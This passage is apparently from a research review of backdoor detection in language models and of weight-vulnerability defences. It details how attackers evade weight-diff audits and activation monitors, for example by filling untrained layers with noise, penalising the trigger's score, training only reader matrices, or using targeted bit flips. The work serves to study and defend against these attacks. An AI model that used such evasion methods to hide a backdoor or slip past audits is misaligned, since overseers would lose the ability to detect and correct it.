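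An attacker who leaves layers 0 to 12 untrained pushes the trace beyond the window the method searches. As a fallback, the method ignores any site whose weights haven't changed, and if that rules out the whole window, it moves to the earliest sites that have changed. This recovered half the triggers. An attacker can disable the fallback by adding plausible weight changes unrelated to the trigger to the untrained layers, so that the method no longer rules out the sites in the window.

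Khilar calls the evasion free in the abstract, but says in the conclusion that it destroys the backdoor about half the time. Each claim matches one of the experiments. Copying a clean model's changes into thirteen layers destroyed 4 of 8 backdoors, while noise of the same size destroyed none of 8 and left the backdoor's success rate at 100%. The attacker can choose noise as the filler, and so evade detection without damaging the backdoor. Khilar's explanation is that later layers depend on the representations they receive, and a coherent update from another model disturbs these more than random noise does. The noise looks less like real fine-tuning, so a defender might be able to test for it, but Khilar didn't try this.

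### Choosing layers by how much they changed

Khilar tried three rules that picked which of the suspect model's weights to search based on where training had changed them, then settled on the fixed window.

The first rule was to search the earliest sites that had changed at all. It recovered 6 of 8 triggers when the attacker left the early layers untrained. It recovered 0 of 10 when the attacker then trained those layers on clean data, because the earliest changed sites were now in those layers.

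The second rule ignored sites that had changed much less than the same sites in clean models. This brought recovery back to 6 of 8, but the rule failed in three other ways:

- When the attacker filled the early layers with changes of normal size, recovery was 0 of 8.
- On GPT-2-medium, longer training on clean data brought the early layers above the threshold, and recovery fell to 1 of 4.
- When a suspect had been trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate, every site fell below the threshold, so the rule had nothing to read.

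The last failure can happen without an attacker, since an honest developer might train that way. Khilar also set the threshold at 80% of the smallest ratio seen among clean models, so collecting more clean models can only loosen it.

The third rule compared each site's change with the median change in the same suspect, so the overall size of the changes didn't matter. On GPT-2-medium, it recovered all four triggers at every length of clean training, up to eight passes through the data. But the largest ratio in an attacker's filled layers was already 0.691, close to the threshold of 0.722, and each doubling of the training multiplied the ratio by 1.16 to 1.39. Khilar expects the rule to fail between 16 and 32 passes but didn't test this.

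Khilar concludes that choosing where to search by the size of the suspect model's weight changes lets the attacker steer the search. The first two rules support this, because the attacker redirected both without touching the backdoor. The case against the third rule is only a prediction. The final method also supports the conclusion, because its fallback depends on the suspect model's weights, though only on whether they changed, and the attacker controlled that too by filling the untrained layers with changes.

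If the auditor always searches a fixed window of layers, the attacker can't influence where the auditor looks but knows in advance which layers to avoid. Khilar accepts that this rule is not safe. A random choice of sites would be harder to steer and to predict, but it has its own problems.

The principle is also limited to choosing sites. For the simpler task of deciding whether a model has any backdoor, Khilar recommends rescaling the suspect model's weight changes to the normal size before scoring them, which does use their magnitudes. Rescaling reduced the number of clean models the detector flagged from 2 of 6 to none, and the detector still caught every backdoored model in the test, including some with filled layers.

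### Why a wider window did not help

If the attacker can move the trace past layer 8, reading more layers may not help the auditor. Khilar scanned layers 0 to 20 on the models with thirteen filled layers and recovered nothing. But on one of those models, reading only layers 14, 16 and 18 ranked the trigger first. The wide scan included those three layers, but it took the maximum score across all layers, so high scores from other layers hid the trigger.

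This happens because some sites are noisier than others. Khilar measured each site's noise ceiling, the highest z that a clean model produced there, and found values from 0.9 to 14.7. A token with a z of 10 is therefore unusual only at the quieter sites, but taking the maximum ignores this difference.

An obvious fix is to divide each z by its site's ceiling. The made-up numbers below show one case where this helps and one where it hurts.

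| Where the trigger shows | Trigger's z and ceiling | Rival's z and ceiling | Winner by maximum | Winner after division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet site | 6, ceiling 2 | 10, ceiling 12 | rival | trigger, 3.0 to 0.8 |
| Noisy site | 20, ceiling 10 | 2.5, ceiling 1 | trigger | rival, 2.5 to 2.0 |

Khilar's models mostly resembled the second row. Division cut recovery of ordinary backdoors from 8 of 8 to 3 of 8. Recovery also fell, from 4 of 8 to 2 of 8, when the untrained block extended to layer 12, the case division was meant to fix. At the MLP sites, the ceilings were highest where ordinary backdoors leave their trace, averaging 9.3 over layers 0 to 8 and 3.3 over layers 10 to 20. Khilar's explanation is that layers that change a lot during fine-tuning produce both more noise and more signal. The ceilings were also hard to estimate, since two clean models could differ by a factor of two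 or three at the same site.

Methods that reward agreement between sites also did worse than taking the maximum. The candidates that score closest to the trigger are often spelling variants of its tokens, and these score high at the same sites.

Reading every layer can work when the auditor can combine the results with other evidence. In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) monitor a fine-tuned model while people use it. For the two output matrices in each layer, they find the 20 directions in which fine-tuning changed the output most. They track how closely the model's activations align with each direction and raise an alarm when any value falls outside its previous range. On nine kinds of backdoored model, the monitor caught 93% to 100% of triggered requests, with false positives below 1%.

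Monitoring more sites also raises the chance of a false alarm. If normal requests arrive in random order, the nth has at most a 2/n chance of setting a new high or low in any one direction. With t directions, its chance of causing a false alarm is at most about 2t/n. A 32-layer model has 1,280 monitored directions, so this bound falls to 1% only after 256,000 requests. The actual rate can be much lower because readings in different directions often move together. The monitor also has to run the model, and it can detect a backdoor only when somebody uses the trigger.

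### Training against the score

The last attacker in Khilar's study avoids no layers and instead adds a training penalty that keeps the trigger's own score low across the window. The backdoor still worked on every test prompt, and accuracy on ordinary questions stayed at 88%. Recovery fell from both triggers to neither at all four penalty strengths. The test was small, with one training run per trigger at each strength, but the attack succeeded in all eight models.

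In all eight models, however, the trigger still ranked first at some individual site. One of the two triggers had a best combined rank between 2 and 8, so a slightly longer list of candidates would have included it. The other's best combined rank was between 161 and 863.

Khilar suggests reporting the top token from each of the ten sites instead of a single answer. This might not be enough, because for one of the triggers, the site that Khilar names is in layer 12, outside the window. On a clean model, every token on the list would be wrong, and Khilar did not measure how often that would cause false alarms. An attacker who expects such a list could also penalise each site's ranking separately.

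### Readers, writers and adapters

Anyone searching for a backdoor must choose which matrices to examine within a layer, as well as which layer. A language model passes a list of numbers, called the residual stream, from layer to layer. Some matrices, called readers, take their input from this stream, and others, called writers, add their output to it. Khilar's method examines readers, while Zhong and Raghunathan's examines writers.

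*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) compared methods on a 4-billion-parameter model. In one test, a trigger makes the model bring up whales in otherwise normal answers. Each method ranks 72,558 tokens, and a good list has a whale-related word near the top. The table gives the best rank of such a word for three methods, which respectively compare writer weights, activations on ordinary text, and the two models' next-token scores on ordinary text.

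| Version of the backdoor | Writer weights | Activations | Outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Trained to leave no trace on ordinary text | 1 | 368 | 8,582 |
| Internal units rearranged | 101 | 2 | 1 |
| Only readers trained | 261 | 1 | 1 |

Attackers can evade each family of methods while keeping the backdoor. Training only the readers leaves the writers unchanged from the base model. Rearranging the internal units changes the order in which the weights are stored but not what the model computes, so subtracting the two models position by position gives mostly noise. Khilar's method subtracts in the same way and should have the same problem. An auditor could probably undo the rearrangement by matching each unit with its counterpart in the base model.

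Petrowitsch and colleagues advise using both weight-based methods and methods that run the model. An attacker might combine the evasions in the table, so passing both kinds of test would not prove that a model is clean.

They also searched the readers for the trigger itself, much as Khilar does. A trigger token ranked first or second in four of six tests, but in those four cases it also ranked high in clean control models trained on the same prompts with normal answers. A high rank therefore shows that fine-tuning trained the model to detect a phrase. The auditor has to run the model to find out whether the phrase activates anything. Khilar's development tests also suggest this. Measured against the base model, the trigger word "protocol" ranked between 1st and 5th in three backdoored models, 107th in a twin trained to answer honestly, and 18,686th in an unrelated clean model.

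A fixed choice of matrices can fail even when nobody is trying to evade it. In Bulut (2026), *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, a script condenses the weight changes into two tables, which a language model then reads. When fine-tuning had changed the weights in all layers, the method flagged 40 of 47 backdoored models and 7 of 320 clean ones. It flagged none of 48 backdoored LoRA adapters, which are small added matrices that many developers train instead of the full weights. One table covers only the last layer's MLP, so it was empty for these adapters, which changed only attention matrices. When the same language model instead read a comparison of outputs from the base and fine-tuned models, it flagged 41 of the 48.

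An auditor can sometimes detect a LoRA backdoor by examining the attention matrices. *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues, 2026) summarises an adapter's changes to four kinds of attention matrix in 20 numbers and uses them to classify the adapter as clean or poisoned. It reports 100% accuracy on three families of small models. The classifier has to be trained on adapters labelled clean or poisoned, which an auditor facing a new kind of attack may not have.

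### How freely an attacker can choose the place

Attackers have some limits on where they can put a backdoor, but these limits don't match Khilar's window. Khilar cites *BadEdit*, a method that plants backdoors by editing weights directly. In GPT2-XL, it worked almost perfectly when confined to the middle layers and worst when confined to the first ten or last five. Khilar also cites *TrojFM*, which changes only the trigger's entries in the embedding table, which holds the model's initial representation of each token. That attack succeeded 93.5% to 98.3% of the time and changed a tiny fraction of Llama-3-8B's weights.

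The embedding table was fixed in all of Khilar's test models, and the method doesn't read it. A backdoor confined to that table would leave every site in the window unchanged, but the auditor can easily close this gap by comparing the table directly with the base model's. The gap in the middle layers is harder to close, because reading more of them brings back the problem with the maximum.

Khilar reports that measurements by Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues also favour later layers. Clean and poisoned adapters were hard to tell apart in early layers, with separation scores of 0.07 and 0.27, compared with 0.74 to 0.79 at layers 21 and 27. The capital-city models did have traces in early layers, a difference Khilar attributes to the type of training. If so, an auditor would need to know how the suspect model was trained before choosing which layers to search, and the attacker also controls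 the training.

The weights that reveal a backdoor are also not necessarily the ones that make it work. When Khilar reset every scanned weight to its original value, the backdoor still succeeded 97% of the time. In another model, the attacker had destroyed the backdoor while trying to disguise it, but the method still ranked the trigger first. The sensitivity scores that defenders use against bit flips measure the effect of changing a weight, so they might not lead an auditor to the weights that reveal a trigger.

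A backdoor can also be very small. Tanveer (2026), in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, planted one in Phi-2 by changing roughly 5,600 of the model's 2.78 billion parameters, or about 0.0002%. The changes were in two matrices, and a check on the structure of individual matrices flagged only one. Direct comparison with the original model revealed a large outlier. Tanveer's full scanner, which can work without the original, identified four of five backdoored models. It labelled the fifth "suspicious", but it also gave that label to all 17 clean models.

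### Evidence from larger models

Khilar's results come from models with at most half a billion parameters, one artificial task and one kind of hidden behaviour. An eighth of the training examples contained the trigger, a much higher share than an attacker might use in a large dataset. Most of the attacks on the method had only one or two training runs per trigger. A third model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, gave similar results for ordinary backdoors, but Khilar left it out of the main count because it learned the task poorly.

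Weight analysis works best on small models with clean versions for comparison. IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, spent several years testing backdoor detectors in its TrojAI programme. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026), concludes that weight analysis is fast but becomes much less effective on large, complex models, where a backdoor's statistical traces become insignificant. Trigger inversion, which searches for an input that activates the backdoor, was arguably the most successful approach as the models grew, but it takes far more computation and requires running the suspect model.

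As further evidence of this trend, Khilar cites a weight-based detector for adapters that had an AUROC of 1.00 on a model with 1.5 billion parameters but only 0.65 on one with 7 billion, where guessing gives 0.50. The whale backdoor shows that searching the weights can still work at 4 billion parameters, but in those tests the backdoor examples made up 20% to 50% of the training data. Petrowitsch and colleagues warn that in a realistic attack, legitimate weight changes could drown out the backdoor.

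### Backdoors that escape even a full search

Some backdoors can escape detection no matter which weights a defender searches. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues first proved this in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022). *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) explains that their proofs cover two kinds of auditor. An attacker can hide a backdoor in any type of model from an auditor who can only send it inputs and observe its outputs. For an auditor who sees every weight and all the training data, the proofs cover only simple networks with one hidden layer, and they assume that certain mathematical problems are too hard for any efficient algorithm.

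*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) extends the result to deep networks and drops the limit on the auditor's computing power. It shows that the weights of a backdoored network and an honest one can have almost the same distribution. The total variation distance δ between the two distributions limits how well any test can tell them apart, as it does for a monitor's readings, even if the test reads all the weights. In the paper's construction, δ shrinks as the first layer compresses its input more.

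The construction applies to networks whose first layer consists of fixed random numbers, whose later layers neither shrink nor magnify differences too much, and whose inputs are whole numbers. Its backdoor also differs from a trigger phrase in that it lets the attacker make a large change to any input while barely changing the output, which could hide a dangerous input from a classifier.

Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, study models closer to those in common use. They start with a trained image classifier, add a weak signal along a secret direction in its final layers, and hide it with random noise. Under a standard hardness assumption, no efficient algorithm can reliably distinguish the result from the same classifier with only the noise added. On CIFAR-10, the backdoor succeeded more than 93% of the time, and the classifier lost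 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points of accuracy.

Choudhary and colleagues argue that a fair detector must accept a noisy version of a classifier, because under their assumptions it gives the same answers as the original. But an auditor who has the original weights can see that somebody changed them, and may reject any model with unexplained noise, even though the proof rules out recognising the backdoor within that noise.

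All these attackers control the weights or the random numbers used in training. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) shows that an attacker who can only poison training data has less freedom. Suppose the trigger is a hidden rule that decides which inputs activate the backdoor, and the rule affects training only through the labels on the examples. If training teaches the model this rule, a defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can reconstruct it by running the same training procedure.

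Khilar presents the capital-city results as an instance of this theorem, but the theorem fits them only loosely. Kaneko's defender already has examples labelled by whether they activate the backdoor, while Khilar's auditor has none and may not know that a backdoor exists. Kaneko also states that the theorem covers reconstruction, not detection. The theorem also doesn't cover Khilar's most effective attacker, whose penalty depends on the trigger, so that training receives information about the trigger that does not come from the labels.

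## Why the weakest layer or weight depends on the input

Defenders who can't check every weight usually rank weights or layers by the average harm a change would do, as SANAI does. But a weight affects the output only through the activation it multiplies, and activations vary with the input, so a weight that hardly matters on average can be the easiest to exploit for a particular input.

### One unit, two inputs

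Take a single unit that computes

y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

and gives the right answer as long as y is positive, so that y is also its margin. Changing weight i by D changes the output by xᵢD. To use up a margin of m, the attacker therefore needs

|D| ≥ m / |xᵢ|

If both weights are 4/9, the inputs (4, 0.5) and (0.5, 4) both have a margin of 2, but they have different weak points.

| Input | Change needed in w₁ | Change needed in w₂ |
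|---|---|---|
| (4, 0.5) | 0.5 | 4 |
| (0.5, 4) | 4 | 0.5 |

Suppose 90% of inputs are of the first kind. The average size of x₁ is 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 3.65, and the average size of x₂ is 0.85. A defender who can check only one weight and chooses it by average input size will check w₁. An attacker can then cause a wrong answer on (0.5, 4) by lowering w₂ by slightly more than 0.5, which the check on w₁ won't detect. On the common inputs, the output falls only from 2 to about 1.75, so their answers stay correct. If the rare kind made up only one input in 10,000, an ordinary accuracy test would probably miss the attack too.

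The average still helps predict a different attack, in which the attacker wants the unit to fail on most inputs. That attacker would choose w₁, because lowering it by the same amount gives wrong answers on 90% of inputs.

Which weight is weaker depends on the activations. The margin is the same for both weights on a given input, so it determines only how easy that input is to attack.

### The smallest change to a whole layer

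Evans and Tanner (2026), in *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks*, extend this calculation to a whole layer. Let z be the activations that enter the layer, and let d be the change in the layer's output that would produce the attacker's chosen result. For a single input, the smallest change to the layer's weights has size

‖ΔW‖ = ‖d‖ / ‖z‖

where ‖ΔW‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The formula is exact if the later layers are locally invertible, meaning that each nearby output comes from only one setting of this layer's output.

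The optimal attack changes each weight in proportion to the activation it multiplies. In the unit above, ‖z‖ is 4.03 for both inputs, so the smallest change has size 0.50 for both. But nearly all of that change falls on w₁ for (4, 0.5) and on w₂ for (0.5, 4).

The later layers determine how large d has to be. For small changes, let q be the gradient of the margin with respect to the layer's output. If the attacker only needs to bring the margin to zero, then

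‖ΔW‖ ≈ m / (‖q‖ · ‖z‖)

A layer is weak on an input if it receives large activations and later layers strongly propagate changes in its output. Both conditions can vary with the input because many networks contain operations that block some paths only on certain inputs.

The weakest layer can change even without such steps. In this two-layer network, the first layer has the weight w = 1 and a constant of 2, and the second has the weight v = 2:

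score = v(wx + 2)

| Input x | Score | Change in w that brings the score to zero | Change in v that brings the score to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| 4 | 12 | 1.5 | 2 |

The second layer is weaker for x = 1, and the first is weaker for x = 4. When x rises from 1 to 4, the first layer's input quadruples, while the second layer's only doubles, from 3 to 6.

Evans and Tanner checked their exact formula on one input to a five-layer network. It predicted that changing the network's answer would require a weight change of at least 0.421 in the first layer, or about 0.104 in either of the last two. They then trained one layer at a time to change the answer while keeping the weight changes small. Every successful change was larger than the predicted minimum, and the closest was 0.110 against 0.104. Other networks had a different order. In a ten-layer linear network, the first layer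 again needed the largest change, but the required change grew with depth from the second layer on, then fell at the last layer. In Phi-2, a language model, they estimated that later layers were more sensitive than early ones. These experiments compare layers within a network, so the claim that the order also changes between inputs depends on the formula.

They also give a weaker guarantee that covers changes to any number of layers at once. If L limits how fast the class scores can change as the weights change, no change smaller than

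m / (√2 · L)

can alter the answer on that input. For one image and a ResNet-18 classifier, the margin was 2.55 and L was about 564, which gives a limit of 0.0032. Evans and Tanner tested this by pruning the network, which sets some weights to zero. Pruning 10% of the weights stayed below the limit and left the answer unchanged. The answer changed only at 17%, when the total change was 0.0914, almost 30 times the limit. The guarantee is cautious because it allows for the most harmful possible direction, and it depends on an estimate of L. It also applies to one image at a time, and an image with a smaller margin would usually have a lower limit.

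### Bit flips aimed at one image

Bit-flip attackers have been able to exploit these differences since at least 2019. *Terminal Brain Damage* (Hong, Frigo and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes damaging a whole model from making it misclassify one chosen image. In a CIFAR-10 classifier with 2.5 million parameters, about 1.2 million contained a bit that cut accuracy by more than a tenth when flipped alone. Far fewer could make the model assign a chosen image to a chosen class while reducing accuracy by less than a twentieth. The number depended on the image and the target class. About 3,000 parameters could make the model classify the test image from class 3 as class 6, and about 8,000 could make it classify the one from class 6 as class 3.

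Those parameters were 32-bit numbers, where flipping one bit can change the value enormously. In *Versatile Weight Attack via Flipping Limited Bits*, Bai, Wu and colleagues (2022) attacked quantised networks, where several flips are usually necessary. Their single-sample attack targets one image and changes only the last-layer weights that feed the image's true class and the attacker's target class. It minimises a weighted sum of two losses, with a cap on the number of flips. One loss falls as the target class overtakes the true class on that image. The other rises if the network starts to misclassify a set of ordinary images.

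Bai and colleagues attacked 1,000 ImageNet images, one at a time, in an 8-bit ResNet-18. The attack succeeded every time with an average of 7.37 bit flips, and overall accuracy fell from 69.50% to 69.41%. Progressive bit search had needed 13 flips to reduce the same architecture to guessing, so changing one answer takes fewer flips and is much harder to notice. However, the attack needed about 70 flips per image on VGG-16. On CIFAR-10, it lowered a small ResNet's accuracy by about 4 points, probably because two altered classes out of ten affect a much larger share of the test images.

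This attack is evidence that the weakest weights depend on the input, but not that the weakest layer does, because Bai and colleagues confined it to the last layer. A defender who hashed that whole layer, which holds only about 4% of the weights in ResNet-18, would detect the attack. But each attack changes weights for only two of the 1,000 classes, and those two depend on the image and the target, so a monitor that covered only part of the layer would miss many attacks.

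### Activations that magnify a fault

In some language models, a few activations are so much larger than the rest that they dominate the formula. In *Rotated Robustness*, Liu and Chen (2026) flipped random bits in OPT-125M, a small language model, at a rate of 3 per 10,000. They measured the damage by perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting text. Most of the 500 trials had little effect, but 26 pushed perplexity above 100, and the worst reached 6,442. Liu and Chen traced representative failures to single bits, all in weights that multiply the same activation, channel 706. Its values reached about 6, while neighbouring channels mostly stayed between −0.2 and 0.2. The same flip can therefore disturb the layer's output about 30 times as much in a weight that multiplies channel 706 as in one that multiplies a neighbouring channel.

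They score each channel by its largest absolute value over a sample of text, where a mean could hide a channel that is usually quiet but sometimes very large. Their defence then spreads the large activations over many channels. It multiplies the activations by a rotation matrix and the weights by its inverse, so the layer's output stays the same apart from rounding. For two channels, the rotation is

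(a, b) → ((a + b)/√2, (a − b)/√2)

Applied to the unit with two weights, it has this effect:

| Input | After rotation | Change needed in new w₁ | Change needed in new w₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 0.5) | (3.18, 2.47) | 0.63 | 0.81 |
| (0.5, 4) | (3.18, −2.47) | 0.63 | 0.81 |

Both inputs now have the same weakest weight, and the smallest change that works rises from 0.5 to 0.63. The gain is larger with more channels, because spreading one activation evenly over n channels leaves each with 1/√n of its size. Rotation helps against bit-flip attackers because they can usually change only a few weights. An attacker who can adjust every weight a little is unaffected, since rotation leaves ‖z‖ unchanged.

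Progressive bit search pushed perplexity above 100 within 2 to 18 flips on eight undefended language models. With the rotation, it took 79 flips on OPT-125M and 99 on Qwen2.5-0.5B, and the other six models stayed below that level through all 100 flips tested. A rotation designed for compression, which ignores sensitivity, protected five of the eight models about as well, so ranking the channels may matter mainly in the smaller models. The defence made prompt processing 5% to 14% slower and token generation up to 10% slower in the four models timed.

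The tests covered only the weights of linear layers, not embeddings or the scale factors used in quantisation. They also measured average performance on text, and an attack on one chosen prompt could need fewer flips.

### Inputs that use different parts of a model

A mixture-of-experts model contains many alternative sub-networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. Changing a weight in an expert that the router doesn't choose for a token has no effect on that token.

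*Not All Errors Are Equal* (2026) compares a mixture-of-experts version of Phi-3.5 with an ordinary version. Memory faults did noticeably less harm in the mixture-of-experts model, because only 20% to 30% of its experts were active on the two tasks tested. But a single error in the router can send tokens to the wrong experts and severely reduce performance. Random errors rarely hit the router, because it makes up less than 0.1% of the parameters. An attacker can target it deliberately, but it is small enough for a defender to check in full with little computation.

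*ReviveMoE* (2026) tests what happens when experts fail completely. In DeepSeek V3, a large language model, disabling up to 1 in 32 experts had little effect on accuracy, even when the disabled experts were the ones each task used most. This result applies less to corrupted experts, because the router replaces a disabled expert with another but keeps using a corrupted one.

Experiments on attention heads give more direct evidence that the important sites differ between kinds of input. In *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation*, Furniturewala and Zubiaga (2025) studied classifiers that flag toxic text. They switched off one head at a time and measured the change in loss, first on ordinary text and then on text an attacker had altered to fool the classifier. If switching off a head reduces the loss on altered text, that head was helping the attack succeed.

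In Llama Guard 2, a safety classifier with 8 billion parameters, the ten attention heads that mattered most on ordinary text were in layers 7 to 14. The ten that helped the attack most were all different heads, and four of the top five were in layers 0 and 1. Switching off one head in layer 1 raised accuracy on altered text by 37.3 percentage points. A designer who ranked heads on ordinary text alone would overlook these early heads, although a monitor on later layers might still detect their effects.

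Results for two smaller classifiers, BERT and RoBERTa, differed by dataset. On ToxiGen, a set of machine-written statements about minority groups, the heads that mattered on ordinary and altered text were again largely different. But on Jigsaw, which contains comments written by people, the same head in each model mattered most on both kinds of text. In each model, the head that helped the attack most was also the same for both datasets. Heads chosen using half of the altered texts worked equally well on the other half, to within one percentage point. The important heads therefore depended more on whether the text was altered than on which altered text it was. All the altered texts came from one attack method, so a different attack might exploit other heads.

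### How much vulnerability varies between inputs

Research on soft errors (random bit errors from causes such as radiation) has measured how vulnerable networks are on individual inputs. In *Adaptive Soft Error Protection for Neural Network Processing*, Xue, Liu and colleagues (2024) flipped random bits in images and in the calculations of two networks, an image classifier and an object detector. Some inputs were almost unaffected, while others were extremely sensitive. The spread was wide for the classifier and narrower for the detector.

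These measurements show that some inputs are easier to disrupt than others, but not that the weakest layer changes from one input to the next. Differences in margin alone could explain why some inputs are easier to disrupt.

Xue and colleagues use this variation to reduce computation. A small neural network predicts which inputs and layers are vulnerable, and the system applies strict error checks only there. This cut the extra arithmetic by an average of 42.12% compared with protecting a fixed set of layers, with no loss of reliability. The reduction ranged from 4% to 82%, depending on the network, the data and the number of errors. Total running time fell by only 3% to 6% compared with checking everything, because the checks take up a small part of it. The design assumes random errors. An attacker who can alter the input might find a version that the predictor wrongly labels as safe.

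### Weak points that every input shares

Other results suggest that a model's weakest weights hardly depend on the data. Almalky, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Invisible Hands*, looked for vulnerable weights in language models without using gradients or the victim's data. They first choose the layer that most changes the spread of the activations, as measured by their standard deviation. Within that layer, they score the weight that connects input channel j to output i by

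|Wᵢⱼ| · ‖Aⱼ‖

where Aⱼ holds the channel's activations over a sample of text. They then flip the top bit of each high-scoring weight in turn and keep the flip that does the most damage.

They chose the weights using ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, and the damage carried over to every other task they tested. In a 4-bit version of Llama-2-7B, one flip raised perplexity on Wikipedia text from 13.8 to 665. The same flip cut accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 39.5% to 23.5%, about the level of guessing. When they repeated the search with three other datasets, they found the same layer and nearly the same weights.

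The attack in *Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization* (Galil, Kimhi and El-Yaniv, 2026) requires no data. It flips the sign bits of large weights in early layers, with at most one flip in each convolution kernel, a small grid of weights that detects a pattern such as an edge. Two flips cut the accuracy of ResNet-50 on ImageNet by 99.8%. In many of the networks tested, flipping as many as 100,000 random sign bits had no consistent effect. Two sign flips in different experts also reduced the accuracy of Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, a mixture-of-experts model, from 78% to zero. A long answer passes many tokens through the router, so even a damaged expert that few tokens use may eventually corrupt the answer.

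The margin formula is consistent with both results. Flipping the sign of a weight w changes it by 2|w|, so the output changes by 2|w| times the activation. Early kernels process the pixels of every image, and some channels in language models have large activations on almost any text. Weights that multiply consistently large activations are therefore weak whatever the input.

The method in *Invisible Hands* may also be part of the reason its datasets agree, because it chooses one layer before comparing any weights. Progressive bit search compares all layers, and in the NeuroPots tests the layers it chose changed with the batch of images.

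Both studies mainly measure damage to the whole model. An attacker who wants one wrong answer has reason to avoid weights that every input relies on, because changing them would be obvious. In the unit with two weights, an attacker could also get a wrong answer on (0.5, 4) by lowering w₁ by 4, but this would reduce the output on the common inputs by 16. Lowering w₂ instead would produce the same wrong answer and reduce the output on the common inputs by only 0.25. The best weights for a discreet attack have large activations on the chosen input and small ones elsewhere, but an average ranks these weights low.

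A fixed monitor on the shared weak points is therefore useful against sabotage. Galil and colleagues found that protecting a small fraction of sign bits made models substantially more resistant to their attack. Almalky and colleagues protected the weights they had found in Mistral-7B and repeated their search. The new attack needed more bit flips, and the number rose again when they also protected the next set of weights. These results don't show that protecting the same weights would safeguard a particular answer.

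### Ranking sites by more than an average

A designer can test for this problem by reporting how sensitivity is distributed across inputs. For the unit with two weights, the size of the activation gives these scores:

| Score | w₁ | w₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 3.65 | 0.85 |
| Median | 4 | 0.5 |
| 95th percentile | 4 | 4 |
| Maximum | 4 | 4 |

The 95th percentile shows that w₂ can be as dangerous as w₁, which the mean and median do not show. The right percentile depends on how rare the vulnerable inputs are. If they made up 1% of inputs instead of 10%, the 95th percentile of w₂ would also be 0.5. Dividing each activation by that input's margin before ranking would improve the score, because a small change is enough to move an input across a nearby decision boundary.

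The maximum is the appropriate score when a single wrong answer would be serious, but it reflects only the inputs sampled. Liu and Chen used 128 passages to find sensitive channels. If one passage in 1,000 activates an unusual channel, a random sample of 128 will contain no such passage 88% of the time. Designers should therefore search for inputs that an attacker would care about, such as stop signs for a driving system or prohibited requests for a safety classifier. The results for Llama Guard 2 are a reason to also include inputs that an attacker has already altered.

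A further test is to measure how many sites need protection as the number of inputs grows. Let cᵢ(x) be the smallest change at site i that makes the answer on input x wrong, and let B be the largest change the attacker can make. For a set of inputs X, the sites that need protection are

P(X) = all sites i with cᵢ(x) ≤ B for at least one x in X

Suppose each input makes 1% of sites vulnerable. The size of P(X) then depends on how much those sites overlap across inputs. The table compares complete overlap with sites drawn at random for each input.

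| Inputs | Sites to protect, complete overlap | Sites to protect, random draws |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 1% | 10% |
| 100 | 1% | 63% |
| 500 | 1% | 99% |

Each attack by Bai and colleagues alters weights in one layer that belong to two of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. They attacked 1,000 images using 50 target classes. If the images were drawn uniformly at random from all the classes, the attacks together would involve about 650 classes. Covering the weights of a few sensitive classes would therefore stop few of these attacks.

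If P(X) stops growing while still small, a fixed set of sites can protect the inputs that matter. If it keeps growing, the defender has to check nearly every site or choose sites separately for each input.

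## Detectors that follow each input through the layers

Some detectors vary which neurons they examine, or which examples they use for comparison, depending on the input. They record how the input's activations change from layer to layer and check whether the sequence resembles those of harmless inputs. An attacker then has to imitate the whole sequence, which should be harder than imitating the activations at one layer.

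### Activation paths in an image classifier

Gan, Qiu and colleagues (2020), in *Ptolemy*, trace the neurons that contributed most to a network's answer. The basic version starts after the network has classified an image and works backwards:

1. Take the output neuron of the predicted class.
2. List the products of weight and activation that the network added up to get this neuron's value. Select the largest ones until their sum reaches a share θ of the value. The neurons that supplied them count as important.
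3. Repeat step 2 for each important neuron, layer by layer, back to the first layer.
4. Record the result as a string of bits, with a 1 for each important neuron. This is the image's activation path.

The designer traces correctly classified training images in advance and builds a class path for each class from every neuron that was important for at least one of its images. The class path hardly grows after about 100 images. For a new image, the detector measures how much its path overlaps with the class path of the predicted class. A random forest, which combines the votes of 100 small decision trees, then labels the image harmless or adversarial.

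In the small classifier with eight weights, the input (1.0, 0.8) gives class A a score of 1.2, all of it from h₁. The largest contribution to h₁ is 2.0 from x₁, so with θ = 0.5 the path is x₁, h₁, A. The altered input (0.88, 0.92) has the path x₂, h₂, B. But a natural object of class B with measurements (0.8, 1.0) has the same path, so the detector would miss the attack. The method needs a network with many paths to the same class.

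Large networks have many such paths. Usually fewer than 5% of neurons are important for a given image. In AlexNet, the paths of ten random ImageNet classes overlapped by 36% on average, and in ResNet-18, the paths of the ten CIFAR-10 classes overlapped by 61%. With θ = 0.5, Ptolemy reached an average AUROC of 94% on AlexNet against five standard attacks. An earlier detector, described in *Adversarial Defense Through Network Profiling Based Path Extraction* (2019), also used path similarity, and detected six kinds of attack.

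### What happens when the attacker matches more layers

Gan and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows how Ptolemy works and uses feature matching to copy a harmless image's activations in the last n of AlexNet's eight layers. For each original image, they tried five harmless images and kept the closest match. The attack always changed AlexNet's answer.

Detection fell as n, the number of layers matched, rose. The attack that matched only three layers was easier to detect than ordinary attacks, probably because the rest of the path still came from the original image. The attack that matched all eight layers was the most effective, though Gan and colleagues still judged Ptolemy robust to it.

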